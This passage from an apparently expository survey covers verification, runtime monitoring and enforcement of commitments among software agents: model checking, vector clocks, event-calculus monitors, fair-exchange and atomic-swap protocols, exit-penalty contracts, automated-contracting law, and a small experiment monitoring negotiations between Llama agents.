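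Strategies can also depend on resources. Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and colleagues developed versions of ATL in which actions consume resources, so a formula can express that Alice is able to get the novel with a budget of $12. If actions can only consume resources, these formulas are decidable, because a budget can shrink in only finitely many ways. If actions can also produce resources, an agent might accumulate any amount, and the number of situations to check is infinite.

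In 2010 Nils Bulling and Berndt Farwer proved that several logics that allow resources to be produced are undecidable. Such proofs use resource amounts as the counters of a simple machine that can carry out any computation. Alechina, Logan and colleagues later found versions with production that are decidable. It helps if agents can always do nothing without using resources. Even so, for one of these logics the worst-case running time is doubly exponential. Trade within a fixed group avoids the infinite case because it only moves existing resources around.

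### The protocol and the agents that run it

Model checking covers every run of the model, but the agents may do things the model leaves out. In the insurance study, the formulas for violations were all false because the agents in the model kept their promises. When Bentahar and colleagues considered a policyholder who fails to pay the insurer, MCMAS found a violation. Baldoni and colleagues examine only whether a protocol lets its participants judge one another, because an agent's compliance depends on its internal decisions.

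The model can also misrepresent the protocol, as a formal translation can misrepresent a contract, so a property that holds in the model may fail in the protocol.

Verification can cover the agents as well as the protocol. *PROMOCA* (Günay, Liu and Zhang, 2016) presents a language in which developers describe their own agent's rules, goals and beliefs about how others will behave. The program calculates the probability that the agent keeps its commitments and compares it with a chosen threshold. In one example, a merchant has a 10% chance of delivering late in bad weather. If the weather is bad 30% of the time and the merchant is otherwise punctual, a single delivery has a 97% chance of being on time, but five independent deliveries have an 86% chance of all being on time. ProMoca assumes the worst case where the model leaves something open, so without an estimate for the weather it would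 use a 90% chance of on-time arrival for each delivery.

State explosion affects this method too. In one case, a manufacturer has to service an aircraft engine every month, and a failure in one month raises the risk in the next. ProMoca took 0.4 seconds to check a six-month agreement and 242 seconds to check a twelve-month one. The general-purpose tool PRISM exceeded the 20-minute limit for agreements of ten months or more. ProMoca is faster partly because it reduces the number of states when some commitments are independent. It checked 100 successive insurance claims in under a tenth of a second because each claim can be checked separately.

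ProMoca does not supply a counterexample when the probability is too low. Many runs may contribute to the shortfall, so it is unclear which would explain it. The result also depends on the developer's beliefs about the other agents, who may behave differently.

Some agents create new protocols while running, so no designer can check these in advance. In *Automated Analysis of Commitment Protocols Using Probabilistic Model Checking*, Günay, Song and colleagues point out that such agents have to verify each new protocol themselves, in light of their own goals and beliefs.

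Software can also force part of an agent's behaviour to match the model. An adapter like those Orpheus generates can stop an agent from sending messages the protocol does not allow, but it cannot make the shop deliver. The shop can still take the money and wait, and detecting this requires monitoring the purchase as it happens.

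## Monitoring whether agents comply

Runtime monitoring checks a single run against a specification while the run is happening. It needs no model of the agents, so it works even if their owners keep the programs secret. In *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Artikis and Pitt point out that agents with different owners may break the rules by choice or by accident.

### Satisfied, violated or still open

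A monitor receives the trace one event at a time and gives a verdict after each event. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict by considering every way the trace could continue. If all continuations satisfy the property, the verdict is "satisfied". If none do, it is "violated". Otherwise the question is still open. Some properties can never receive one of the two final verdicts:

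| Property | Can a monitor report "satisfied"? | Can it report "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop delivers the novel by Friday | Yes, on delivery | Yes, after Friday |
| The shop delivers the novel at some point | Yes, on delivery | No |
| The shop never discloses Alice's address | No | Yes, on disclosure |
| The shop eventually delivers every order it receives | No | No |

In the second row, the promise has no deadline, so nobody can observe a breach, because a delivery could still come later. A model checker can find the violation because it examines infinite runs, but a monitor has only the beginning of a run. With a Friday deadline, the verdict becomes final if nothing has been delivered by then, because any later delivery would be late. The last row combines both difficulties, because another order might always come and the shop might always still deliver it. *Monitoring Data Minimisation*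 (2018) gives the similar example "every request is acknowledged".

Some monitors return more informative verdicts than "open". *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors with two extra verdicts: "presumably true", for a shop that has not disclosed the address so far, and "presumably false", for one that has not delivered so far. The monitors in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) always return yes or no, with a level of confidence. They assume that the system moves among finitely many states with fixed probabilities, which does not hold if a shop changes its policy. A confidence level is also weaker grounds for a complaint than a missed deadline.

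### Judging others from one's own messages

In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, Venkatraman and Singh (1999) developed a method that lets an agent check whether the others keep their commitments, using only the messages it has sent or received. Their example is a fish market. An auctioneer offers a bucket of fish at a stated price, and each bidder says yes or no. If exactly one says yes, that bidder gets the fish. If nobody does, the auctioneer lowers the price, and if several do, the auctioneer raises it. In terms of commitments, the auctioneer promises to sell if exactly one bidder says yes, and a bidder who says yes promises to pay if the fish arrives.

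The agents need to know the order of events, but messages take time to arrive and the agents share no clock. Each agent therefore keeps a list of counters, called a vector clock, with one counter per agent. It adds 1 to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message, and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises any counter that is lower than the matching one in the message to that value.

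| Message | Auctioneer's counter | Bidder 1's counter | Bidder 2's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer offers bidder 1 the fish for 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Auctioneer offers bidder 2 the fish for 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder 1 says no | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 says no | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Auctioneer offers bidder 1 the fish for 40 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Auctioneer offers bidder 2 the fish for 40 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Bidder 1 says yes | 5 | 4 | 2 |

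A message comes after another if none of its counters is lower than the other's and at least one is higher. The offers at 40 come after both refusals, so they may be responses to them. Neither refusal comes after the other, because each has at least one higher counter, so neither can have influenced the other.

Each agent arranges the messages it has seen in this order, translates them into operations on commitments, and tests the result against the protocol's rules, which are written in temporal logic. The test is a form of model checking applied to one observed run, so it can prove that an agent broke the rules but not that the agent will always follow them.

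The method works only if creditors see every message that creates or ends a commitment owed to them. Venkatraman and Singh ensure this by prescribing who must receive each message. For example, a debtor who delegates a commitment must tell both the creditor and the new debtor. If bidder 1 wins and then backs out, the auctioneer can prove the breach immediately.

Bidders are in a weaker position to check compliance. If bidder 1 says yes and gets no fish, the auctioneer may have cheated, or bidder 2 may also have said yes, which releases the auctioneer from its commitment to sell. Bidder 1 cannot tell which happened because it has not seen bidder 2's answer. The two bidders can find out by pooling their messages, and in a market where everyone shouts, each has already heard everything. The method also assumes that the network loses no messages and that agents do not forge timestamps. Venkatraman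 and Singh leave to future work the case of agents that fake messages or deny receiving them.

### A late delivery, event by event

Vector clocks put events in order but do not measure time, so they cannot reveal a missed deadline. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, use dates instead. Their program, the reactive event calculus, updates the state of every commitment each time an event arrives. A commitment to bring something about between times T₁ and T₂ follows two rules:

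- It becomes satisfied if an event brings the thing about no earlier than T₁ and no later than T₂.
- It becomes violated if it is still active when any event arrives after T₂.

A promise to keep something true throughout a period, such as a guarantee that a rented car will work, is violated as soon as the condition fails and satisfied only when the period ends without a failure.

Suppose the bookshop's contract has a rule that payment creates a commitment to deliver by Friday. A second rule says that if the book arrives after a violation, the shop must refund $1.20 within a week. Leaving out the full refund for a book that never arrives, a late delivery produces this trace:

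| Day | Event | Delivery by Friday | Refund of $1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alice pays $12 | Active | – |
| Friday | None | Active | – |
| Saturday | Clock signal | Violated | – |
| Monday | The book arrives | Violated | Active |
| Wednesday | The shop refunds $1.20 | Violated | Satisfied |

The program needs the clock signal because it has no clock of its own and does nothing between events. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring Time-Aware Social Commitments with Reactive Event Calculus*, therefore send it regular "tick" events. Without Saturday's tick, the program would detect the breach only when the book arrived, and if no further event came, it would keep listing the commitment as active.

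In the table, the refund satisfies only the commitment to pay it, and the breach stays on record. The 2010 version can instead relabel a broken commitment as "compensated" as soon as the debtor owes a remedy, so Alice's delivery could count as compensated before she had received any money.

The longest example in the 2012 paper is about a car rental. The agency must replace a broken car within two days of the customer's notice and pay $20 for each day of delay. The customer reports a breakdown on day 13, and the replacement, due by day 15, arrives on day 18, so the program creates a commitment to pay $60. This amount could not be set in advance because it depends on when the car arrives.

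On a laptop of the time, the program handled 6,000 events from 200 customers in under five minutes, and no event took longer than 0.3 seconds. Multiplying the number of contract clauses by 50 made no significant difference, but with 20,000 cars instead of 200, the slowest event took 2.5 seconds. The program also slows down during a long run because it keeps every past event.

Someone who acts on a verdict needs it to be irrevocable, meaning that later events can't change it. Verdicts on vague promises can change. If a husband promises his wife "some food" for dinner and buys pizza and then chicken, the program may first report that the pizza fulfilled the promise and later add that the chicken did. Chesani and colleagues give conditions that prevent such changes.

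### Gaps in the record

All these verdicts depend on the recorded events. If nobody records a delivery, the monitor reports a violation by an honest shop. A dishonest shop goes undetected if nobody records Alice's payment, because the commitment to deliver never becomes active. False reports are just as harmful. In the car rental example, the customer's notice ends the agency's record of a working car, so a customer who invents a breakdown puts the agency in breach.

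Some facts also can't be established by observation alone. Artikis and Pitt distinguish physically possessing an object, which anyone can observe, from owning it, which depends on the rules of an institution. A camera can show the carrier handing Alice's book to a neighbour, but not whether that counts as delivery.

An observer can sometimes infer an event that nobody saw. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) calls a fault diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, the observer eventually finds out. A lost parcel can illustrate his four abstract examples. Suppose the carrier's website normally shows Alice a routine update every day, and she knows how the site behaves after a loss.

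| What the website shows | Can Alice discover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Routine updates on the day of the loss and the next day, then a loss notice | Yes, after two days |
| Routine updates forever | No |
| No update on the day of the loss, then routine updates | Yes, immediately, from the gap |
| Routine updates for an unpredictable number of days, then a loss notice | Yes, but the wait has no upper limit |

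The last case counts as diagnosable, but it would not help Alice if she had to claim a refund within 30 days. A designer can check for such problems in advance by using model checking to determine whether a fault is diagnosable.

When the monitor can't see part of the trace, "open" covers different situations, so *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts to distinguish them. One means that the monitor will never be able to decide, however the trace continues, so Alice might as well stop waiting and look for other evidence. Another means that the monitor may still detect that the promise was kept, but will never detect that it was broken.

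Imprecise clocks can also make it unclear whether an agent complied. If the shop's clock and the carrier's can differ by five minutes, a delivery recorded at 12:02 a.m. on Saturday may still have met the Friday deadline. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) considers several observers with imprecise clocks and treats "inconclusive" as a final verdict when no later observation can settle the case.

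### When one failure causes another

Suppose Dana, the supplier with no stock, has promised Alice a lemon by Friday and is relying on Carl's promise to deliver one to Dana by Wednesday. Neither Carl nor Dana delivers. A monitor with access to both promises reports two violations. The commitments establish that Dana can complain to Carl and Alice can complain to Dana, but they do not determine who caused Alice's loss.

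Vector clocks are of limited help. They show which events could have influenced which others, but as Venkatraman and Singh note, there are far more potential causes than real ones. Carl's failure is also the absence of a message, so it has no timestamp. Putting the whole blame on Carl requires showing that Dana would have delivered if the lemon had come, rather than selling it to someone else. The trace contains only what happened, so showing this takes a model of Dana's program or other evidence, such as how reliably Dana has delivered before.

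A contract can specify in advance who bears the risk that Carl fails to deliver the lemon to Dana. If Dana promises Alice the lemon only on condition that Carl delivers it, Alice bears the risk, and Dana breaks no promise if Carl fails. Alice then needs some way to check whether Carl delivered, because Dana could keep the lemon and claim that it never came.

Delegation raises the same issue, because it usually frees the original debtor. Chesani and colleagues point out that the contract's author can instead keep the bookshop's original commitment in force when a wholesaler takes over an order. A missed deadline then puts both in breach, and Alice does not have to find out which was responsible.

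### A checking layer for language-model agents

In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao tested a monitor that sits between language-model agents and can stop a message before the other side receives it. It returns a message that breaks a strict rule to the sender with an error, forwards a merely suspicious one with a note, and logs everything. For bargaining by alternating offers, it has four rules:

- Each offer must have the next turn number.
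- The shares of a good that the two agents demand in their latest offers must not add up to more than the whole.
- Nobody may change the deadline after the start.
- An agent may not make an offer that is worse for itself twice in a row without giving a reason.

These rules are questionable for bargaining. Taken literally, the second forbids both agents to ask for 60% of the same good, but many negotiations begin that way. The fourth treats repeated concessions as a sign of confusion, although conceding step by step is a normal way to reach agreement.

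The agents were two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout 17B. They bargained over two goods with the same values as the processor hours and storage in the earlier example, so an even split achieves 75% of the highest possible total. Each model had 30 trials in each of three conditions: free dialogue, structured messages without checks, and structured messages with checks. The efficiency figures cover only trials that ended in agreement.

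| Model | Condition | Agreement | Mean efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free dialogue | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured, unchecked | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured, checked | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Free dialogue | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Structured, unchecked | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
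| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Structured, checked | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The checks hardly changed mean efficiency, which rose slightly for one model and fell slightly for the other. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the results became more uniform for both. The evidence is much stronger for Llama 3.1, whose standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083. The other model's fell from 0.066 to 0.058, which could easily be chance with only 30 trials per condition. Part of the effect might come from the rule against incompatible demands, which would push agents towards similar divisions if the program enforced it literally.

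Even detecting an agreement proved difficult in free dialogue. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations that their program had counted as failures for Llama 3.1 and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agent never wrote the required word "ACCEPT", and in the other it wrote the word on the same line as the terms. In the third conversation, an agent had added "ACCEPT" to its own counter-offer. Counting the two missed agreements brings the agreement rate to about 97%.

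The second task was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, because a bid affects only whether the bidder wins, not the price. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the agent that valued it at 90 won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm here, since any bid in that range beats 65. But against a rival who bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item the agent valued at 90.

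The checking layer accepted all these bids because they were legal. It can certify that an agent kept its bid secret until the auction closed and did not change it afterwards, but it cannot compare the bid with the agent's private value. The experimenters could do so only because they had set the values. The layer can also certify that an offer came in turn and before the deadline, but not that the offer was sensible or its message honest. An even split of the two goods passes every check but wastes a quarter of the possible value. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that manipulative wording can also pass if it breaks no formal rule.

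In the third task, three agents had to agree unanimously on how to divide five jobs within six rounds, each knowing only its own costs. They failed in 23 of 24 runs, and the one success reached 52% efficiency. The experimenters ran out of computing quota before they could test the checks on this task. They had not saved the conversations, so they could only guess that the agents failed because the required message format and the need for exact agreement were too demanding for an 8-billion-parameter model.

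Albayaydh and Zhao did not test stronger models, so their figures are a poor guide to how today's leading models negotiate. They also paired each model only with copies of itself, but agents with different owners will often run on different models.

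## Enforcing agreements with escrow, penalties and smart contracts

A monitor can establish that Alice took Carl's lemon and kept the kiwi, but it cannot get the kiwi to Bob. One trader has to send a fruit first and then depend on the others to send theirs. If the traders expect cheating, they may all send nothing.

A party that invests first has a similar problem, which economists call hold-up. Suppose Alice orders a novel with a personal binding for $12. The binding costs the shop $8, and the finished book is worth $15 to Alice. Once the shop has paid for the binding, Alice can refuse to pay more than $7.50, half of what the book is worth to her. The shop is better off accepting, because nobody else would buy the book. A shop that foresees this won't make the binding, and the two lose a joint gain of $7.

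Alice could solve this by placing the $12 in escrow, leaving it with a third party that pays the shop on delivery. But a guaranteed payment can cause wasteful investment. Suppose the shop learns, before it starts, that there is a 60% chance Alice will no longer want the book. Binding it now creates $6 of value on average and costs $8, but the shop will still do it because it gets $12 either way.

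### Why two parties cannot manage alone

Suppose Alice and Bob want to exchange signatures on a contract over a network. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) sets two requirements. If both follow the protocol, each must get the other's signature. If only one follows it, the other must not be able to get a signature without giving one. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi had already shown that no protocol meets both requirements if a single message makes a completely unknown signature fully computable.

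The idea of the proof is that one party must get the other's signature first, because neither has the other's signature at the start, both do at the end, and each message informs only its recipient. If Bob gets Alice's signature first, he can stop with a contract signed by her, while she has nothing signed by him. Adding confirmations only changes which message gives him this chance.

A time limit doesn't protect Alice either. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that if messages can take any length of time, Alice can't tell a partner who has quit from one with a slow connection. She will either give up on some honest partners or risk waiting forever. *Fair and optimistic quantum contract signing* (2011) relates the impossibility to a similar result about computers trying to reach consensus over a network with no limit on delays.

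According to Ceragioli and colleagues, Pagnia and Gärtner proved that fair exchange requires a trusted third party even in quite restricted cases. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that, even with known limits on delay, participants who may be malicious need some process that all of them trust from the outset.

Even and colleagues partly solved this problem by letting both signatures become computable gradually. Each party prepares, say, 20 pairs of secret strings, and counts as having signed once the other can produce both halves of any pair. A technique called oblivious transfer gives each party one half of each of the other's pairs without the sender learning which half. The parties then take turns revealing all the strings, one bit at a time.

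To keep every pair incomplete, a cheat must send false bits for one half of each pair. The other party will notice if it already holds that half, so the cheat has to guess which half the other party lacks, and the chance of guessing right 20 times is below one in a million. If Bob stops early, he is at most one bit ahead, so Alice needs about twice as much computation as he does to work out the rest. The exchange is fair only if their computers are about equally fast, and it does not work for physical goods such as a kiwi, which nobody can hand over bit by bit.

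### A third party that rarely has to act

Having a third party collect both items before it releases either is foolproof but extremely costly, as *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) points out, because every exchange uses the third party. In an optimistic protocol, the parties contact it only if something goes wrong. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) describes a version that, for signatures, works roughly as follows:

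1. Alice sends Bob her signature in encrypted form. Bob can verify that it is genuine, but only the third party can decrypt it.
2. Bob sends Alice his signature.
3. Alice sends Bob her signature unencrypted.

If Alice skips the last step, Bob takes her encrypted signature and his own to the third party, which decrypts Alice's signature for Bob and sends Bob's to Alice. If Bob never replies to her first message, Alice asks the third party to cancel the exchange, and it will then refuse to decrypt anything for Bob. The third party must therefore remember which exchanges it has cancelled. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* instead uses a judge who can rule on each dispute without looking up earlier verdicts, but the protocol is fair only with high probability.

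Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely optimistic contract-signing protocol, a signer who prefers not to involve the third party gives the other signer an advantage. While Alice waits for Bob's reply, he can either obtain her signature through the third party or let the exchange lapse, so he can use that time to look for a better offer.

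The third party can restore fairness only if it can replace what is missing, which is possible for a signature it can decrypt but not for a kiwi. Pagnia and colleagues therefore distinguish seven levels of fairness. The highest level requires the system itself to ensure that the honest party gets the item. Compensation by the system ranks lower. For example, if Alice had left a deposit, the third party could pay Bob for the missing kiwi. Outcomes that require a court rank lower still, and the lowest level is no fairness at all. Someone must also check that the items match their descriptions, since a cheat might send a weather forecast instead of an identity card.

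### The fruit cycle as an atomic swap

A blockchain can also serve as the third party. It is a public record that many computers keep and no single party can alter. It can run programs, called smart contracts, that hold and release assets. Suppose each of the three fruits is represented by a token on a different blockchain. No program can then move all three tokens at once, because each blockchain controls only its own token.

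In *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, Herlihy (2018) solves this for a three-way trade with the same structure. He uses a hash function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Alice chooses a secret s and publishes h = H(s). Each trader then places a token in a smart contract that has two locks. The hash lock releases the token to its intended recipient if the recipient submits a value whose hash is h. The time lock returns the token to its owner if the recipient has not done so by a deadline.

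Suppose one hour is always enough for one trader to act and the next to notice.

| Done by hour | Action | Deadline of the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice locks the kiwi for Bob | Hour 6 |
| 2 | Bob locks the mandarin for Carl | Hour 5 |
| 3 | Carl locks the lemon for Alice | Hour 4 |
| 4 | Alice submits s and takes the lemon | – |
| 5 | Carl, who can now read s, takes the mandarin | – |
| 6 | Bob, who can now read s, takes the kiwi | – |

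The locks expire in the reverse of the order in which they were made. If the kiwi's lock also expired at hour 5, Carl could take the mandarin at the last moment and leave Bob no time to use the secret. Carl also has to wait for Bob to lock the mandarin before locking the lemon, because otherwise Alice could take the lemon while Carl had nothing to collect.

With the values from the original example, where each trader starts at 1, a trader who stops can hurt only themselves:

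| Who stops, and when | Alice | Bob | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Anyone, before Alice submits s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl, after Alice takes the lemon | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob, after Carl takes the mandarin | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The last row is the lopsided allocation that Alice could previously force on Bob by keeping the kiwi. Now it occurs only if Bob fails to collect the kiwi. In the row above it, Bob could do even better by reading the secret on the lemon's blockchain and taking the kiwi as well.

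The protocol doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because all three traders trust the blockchains to hold the tokens and keep time. However, someone can tie up other people's tokens for hours by repeatedly proposing attractive swaps and then quitting. Herlihy suggests that traders might have to post bonds, but leaves this to future work. The victims may also have paid transaction fees for nothing. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) notes that earlier research on fair exchange had ignored such costs.

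Herlihy also assumes that everyone prefers the completed swap to no swap. This preference may change while the tokens are locked. If lemons become cheap elsewhere at hour 3, Alice can keep the secret to herself and get the kiwi back, so she can cancel the swap for free.

### Which swaps can work

Herlihy draws a swap as a graph with an arrow from giver to receiver for each transfer. He calls a protocol atomic if it has three properties:

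- all transfers happen if everyone follows the protocol;
- nobody who follows it ends up worse off, whatever the others do;
- no group can gain by deviating from it.

An atomic protocol exists exactly when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any trader to any other. Suppose the fruit traders also planned to give Dana an orange for nothing. They could complete their own cycle and skip the orange, and Dana would have nothing to withhold in return. In a strongly connected graph, if a group withholds a transfer from an honest trader, that trader transfers nothing to anyone else. The next trader along the arrows then does the same, and so on until the group itself misses a transfer.

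One secret is enough for the fruit traders because Alice belongs to the only cycle. In larger swaps, enough traders must create secrets that every cycle contains at least one of them. Simple deadlines can then fail, because every trader who did not create a given secret needs the lock on what it receives to expire later than the lock on what it gives, and the traders in a cycle cannot all meet this condition. Herlihy's general protocol therefore makes each deadline depend on the path the secret has travelled, and requires a signature from every trader on that path.

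Each smart contract in the general protocol must store the whole graph, and setting up the swap involves NP-hard problems. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (2024) identifies exactly which graphs the simple locks work for. These graphs, called reuniclus graphs, include all strongly connected graphs in which a single trader belongs to every cycle.

### A smart contract that checks policies

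The atomic swap carries out a trade that the parties have already chosen. In the 2026 MuAC paper, Ceragioli and colleagues describe a smart contract that also checks whether the trade satisfies everyone's exchange policies. All tokens must be on one blockchain. Their owners transfer them to the contract, which keeps a table of who owns what, stores the policies, and lets owners withdraw their tokens at any time.

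Suppose Alice wants a lemon. A program on her computer reads the table and the policies, looks for an exchange that would give her one, and constructs a proof that the exchange is fair. If she approves, the program sends the new allocation and the proof to the smart contract. The smart contract checks the proof against the current table and, if the proof is valid, updates all three traders' holdings in one step.

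Finding a proof can take a very long time, and users pay for every instruction the blockchain executes, so the search runs off the blockchain. Checking a proof takes time proportional to its number of steps. Nobody has to trust Alice's program, because the smart contract rejects a faulty proof. If Carl withdraws the lemon before the proof arrives, the proof no longer fits the table and the exchange does not happen.

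Ceragioli and colleagues consider three kinds of attack. In a trickery attack, a user gets an honest trader to accept a bad exchange, such as giving two lemons for one kiwi. No valid proof exists for such an exchange. In a repudiation attack, a user backs out of an agreed exchange, and in an infringement attack, a user takes the payment and delivers nothing. These last two attacks fail because the smart contract already holds the tokens. The contract can also treat a series of exchanges as one step, so Dana, the supplier with no stock, can pass on Carl's lemon without anyone extending credit.

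These guarantees apply only to what the smart contract controls. It can transfer a token that represents a kiwi, but a warehouse still has to hand over the fruit. The policies are public, which makes each decision easy to justify but weakens their owners' bargaining positions. Ceragioli and colleagues present the design in pseudocode and leave the security of any particular blockchain to its developers.

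### Paying to leave a contract

Preventing every breach is not always desirable. Suppose a seller agrees to sell a good for 10 to a buyer who values it at 12, and then someone else offers 15. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose contracts that either party can leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. With a penalty of 3, both original parties gain from the breach:

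| | Seller receives | First buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead | 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| The seller leaves for the offer of 15 | 15 − 3 = 12 | 3 |

Any penalty between 2 and 5 would benefit both the seller and the first buyer. With a penalty of 1, the seller would also leave for an offer of 11.50, although the first buyer values the good more than that. With a penalty above 5, the seller would refuse the offer of 15. With a penalty of exactly 2, the seller would leave only for offers above 12, but setting it requires knowing the first buyer's valuation, which that buyer has reason to exaggerate.

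A contract could instead list the events that cancel it. Sandholm and Lesser object that owners rarely know all the relevant events, that combinations of these events quickly become unmanageable, and that an agent may lie about an event only it can observe. With an exit penalty, each agent decides for itself whether to leave and does not have to prove anything.

But an agent may wait for the other to leave first. Suppose the buyer might have found a cheaper supplier, and will leave with probability p if the seller stays. Leaving now gives the seller 12. If the seller waits, it gets 18 if the buyer leaves (15 from the new customer and 3 from the buyer) and 10 if the buyer stays. Waiting is therefore worth 10 + 8p on average, which is more than 12 if p exceeds 1/4. If the seller waits and the buyer stays, the good goes to someone who values it at 12 although someone else would have paid 15.

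The rules for leaving an agreement affect how much agents wait. If they decide in sequence, the second agent has no reason to wait, but the first is more reluctant to leave than if both decided simultaneously. Agents are least reluctant when they decide simultaneously and neither pays if both leave. Sandholm and Lesser still recommend sequential decisions because that game has only one equilibrium, which makes it easier to play. For agents that decide simultaneously without a third party, they suggest exchanging encrypted decisions and then the keys. This stops agents from changing their decisions, but the agents also need a rule for when one of them withholds its key.

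Exit penalties can make deals possible despite this waiting. In one of their examples, a contractor needs a task done and expects an outside offer between 0 and 100, averaging 50. A contractee who could do the task expects an outside offer between 0 and 110, averaging 55. No fixed price suits both, because the contractor will pay at most 50 and the contractee wants at least 55. With a price of 52.50 and exit penalties of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee, the contractor pays about 45.80 on average and the contractee receives about 61.70. Both benefit because each can still take an unusually good outside offer.

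The calculation assumes that the agents know the probabilities of each other's offers and care only about average payoffs. Someone must also be able to collect the penalties, and a smart contract could make this possible by holding a deposit from each side.

### Repeated dealing and reputation

Agents can sometimes do without deposits if they expect to trade again. Suppose the fruit traders receive new fruits every week and repeat their exchange. By keeping the kiwi, Alice gets 3 instead of 2 once. If Bob and Carl then refuse to trade with her, she gets 1 instead of 2 in every later week. Let d be her weekly discount factor, which here includes the chance that they meet again. Cheating gains her 1 now and costs her

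d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d),

so she does best to stay honest if d is at least 1/2. Slow detection weakens this incentive. If she could cheat for two weeks before the others noticed, d would have to be at least 0.71.

The threat works only if Alice can't easily replace Bob and Carl. In a large market, other traders have to learn what she did, and their information must be accurate, or a rival could ruin her with false complaints. She must also be unable to return under a new name. An entry fee larger than her possible gain from cheating would discourage this, but it would also burden honest newcomers. If everyone knows which exchange will be the last, the threat doesn't deter cheating in that exchange, and by the same reasoning it can fail in all the earlier ones.

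### When software binds its owner

A court can enforce an agreement between strangers if the law recognises what their programs agreed. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted a model law to address this question and adopted it in July 2024. The UN General Assembly followed in December with a resolution, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), adopted without a vote. A model law is a template and has no force in a country until that country's legislature enacts it.

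Under UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, a court may not reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on how to attribute a program's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the program for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law explains that automated systems are tools without a will or legal personality. It also distinguishes attribution, which identifies the person behind an offer, from liability, which is determined by other law.

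Suppose the bookshop's agent offers the $12 novel for 12 cents and Alice's agent accepts. The offer counts as the shop's, but an optional article would stop Alice from relying on it if the shop could not reasonably have expected the offer and Alice knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. The shop would have a much weaker case at $9, which could be an ordinary discount.

If both sides use agents, perhaps no person saw the price before the sale. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish what a party knows or intends in such cases, for instance from how its system was programmed, but left this to judges. A smart contract may also have transferred the payment and the book's token before anyone complains. Even if the shop is legally entitled to get the token back, it may still need Alice's cooperation or a court order against her.

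## Binding contracts in cooperative AI

When a court or a smart contract can enforce an agreement, the agreement can change which choices are in an agent's interest. Cooperative AI studies this effect along with other ways of getting agents to work together. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines the field as AI research that tries to help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It lists four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems.

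Commitment matters because agents can fail to cooperate even when they understand each other perfectly. Singh treats a commitment as a promise that the debtor may break, whereas Dafoe and colleagues study devices that make an agent keep its word. A "soft" device changes the agent's incentives, for example through a penalty. A "hard" device removes options, as when an invader burns the boats it would need to retreat. Some devices need only one agent, while others, such as legal contracts, take effect only when several agents consent. One-sided promises can also form a joint agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits to award its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote if enough other states do the same.

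### A payment that changes the game

In a social dilemma, each player's own incentive leads to an outcome that is worse for everyone. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second. The contract in the last column requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2.

| Alice | Bob | No contract | Contract |
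|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without the contract, Alice gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Under the contract, Alice gets 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, whatever Bob does, so cooperation is her dominant choice. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation dominant. When both cooperate, nobody pays.

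This contract states no duty, unlike one written in Symboleo or CL. Alice cooperates only because defecting would leave her worse off. If the payment were 0.50, the contract would still be valid but would not change anyone's behaviour.

### Contracts between learning agents

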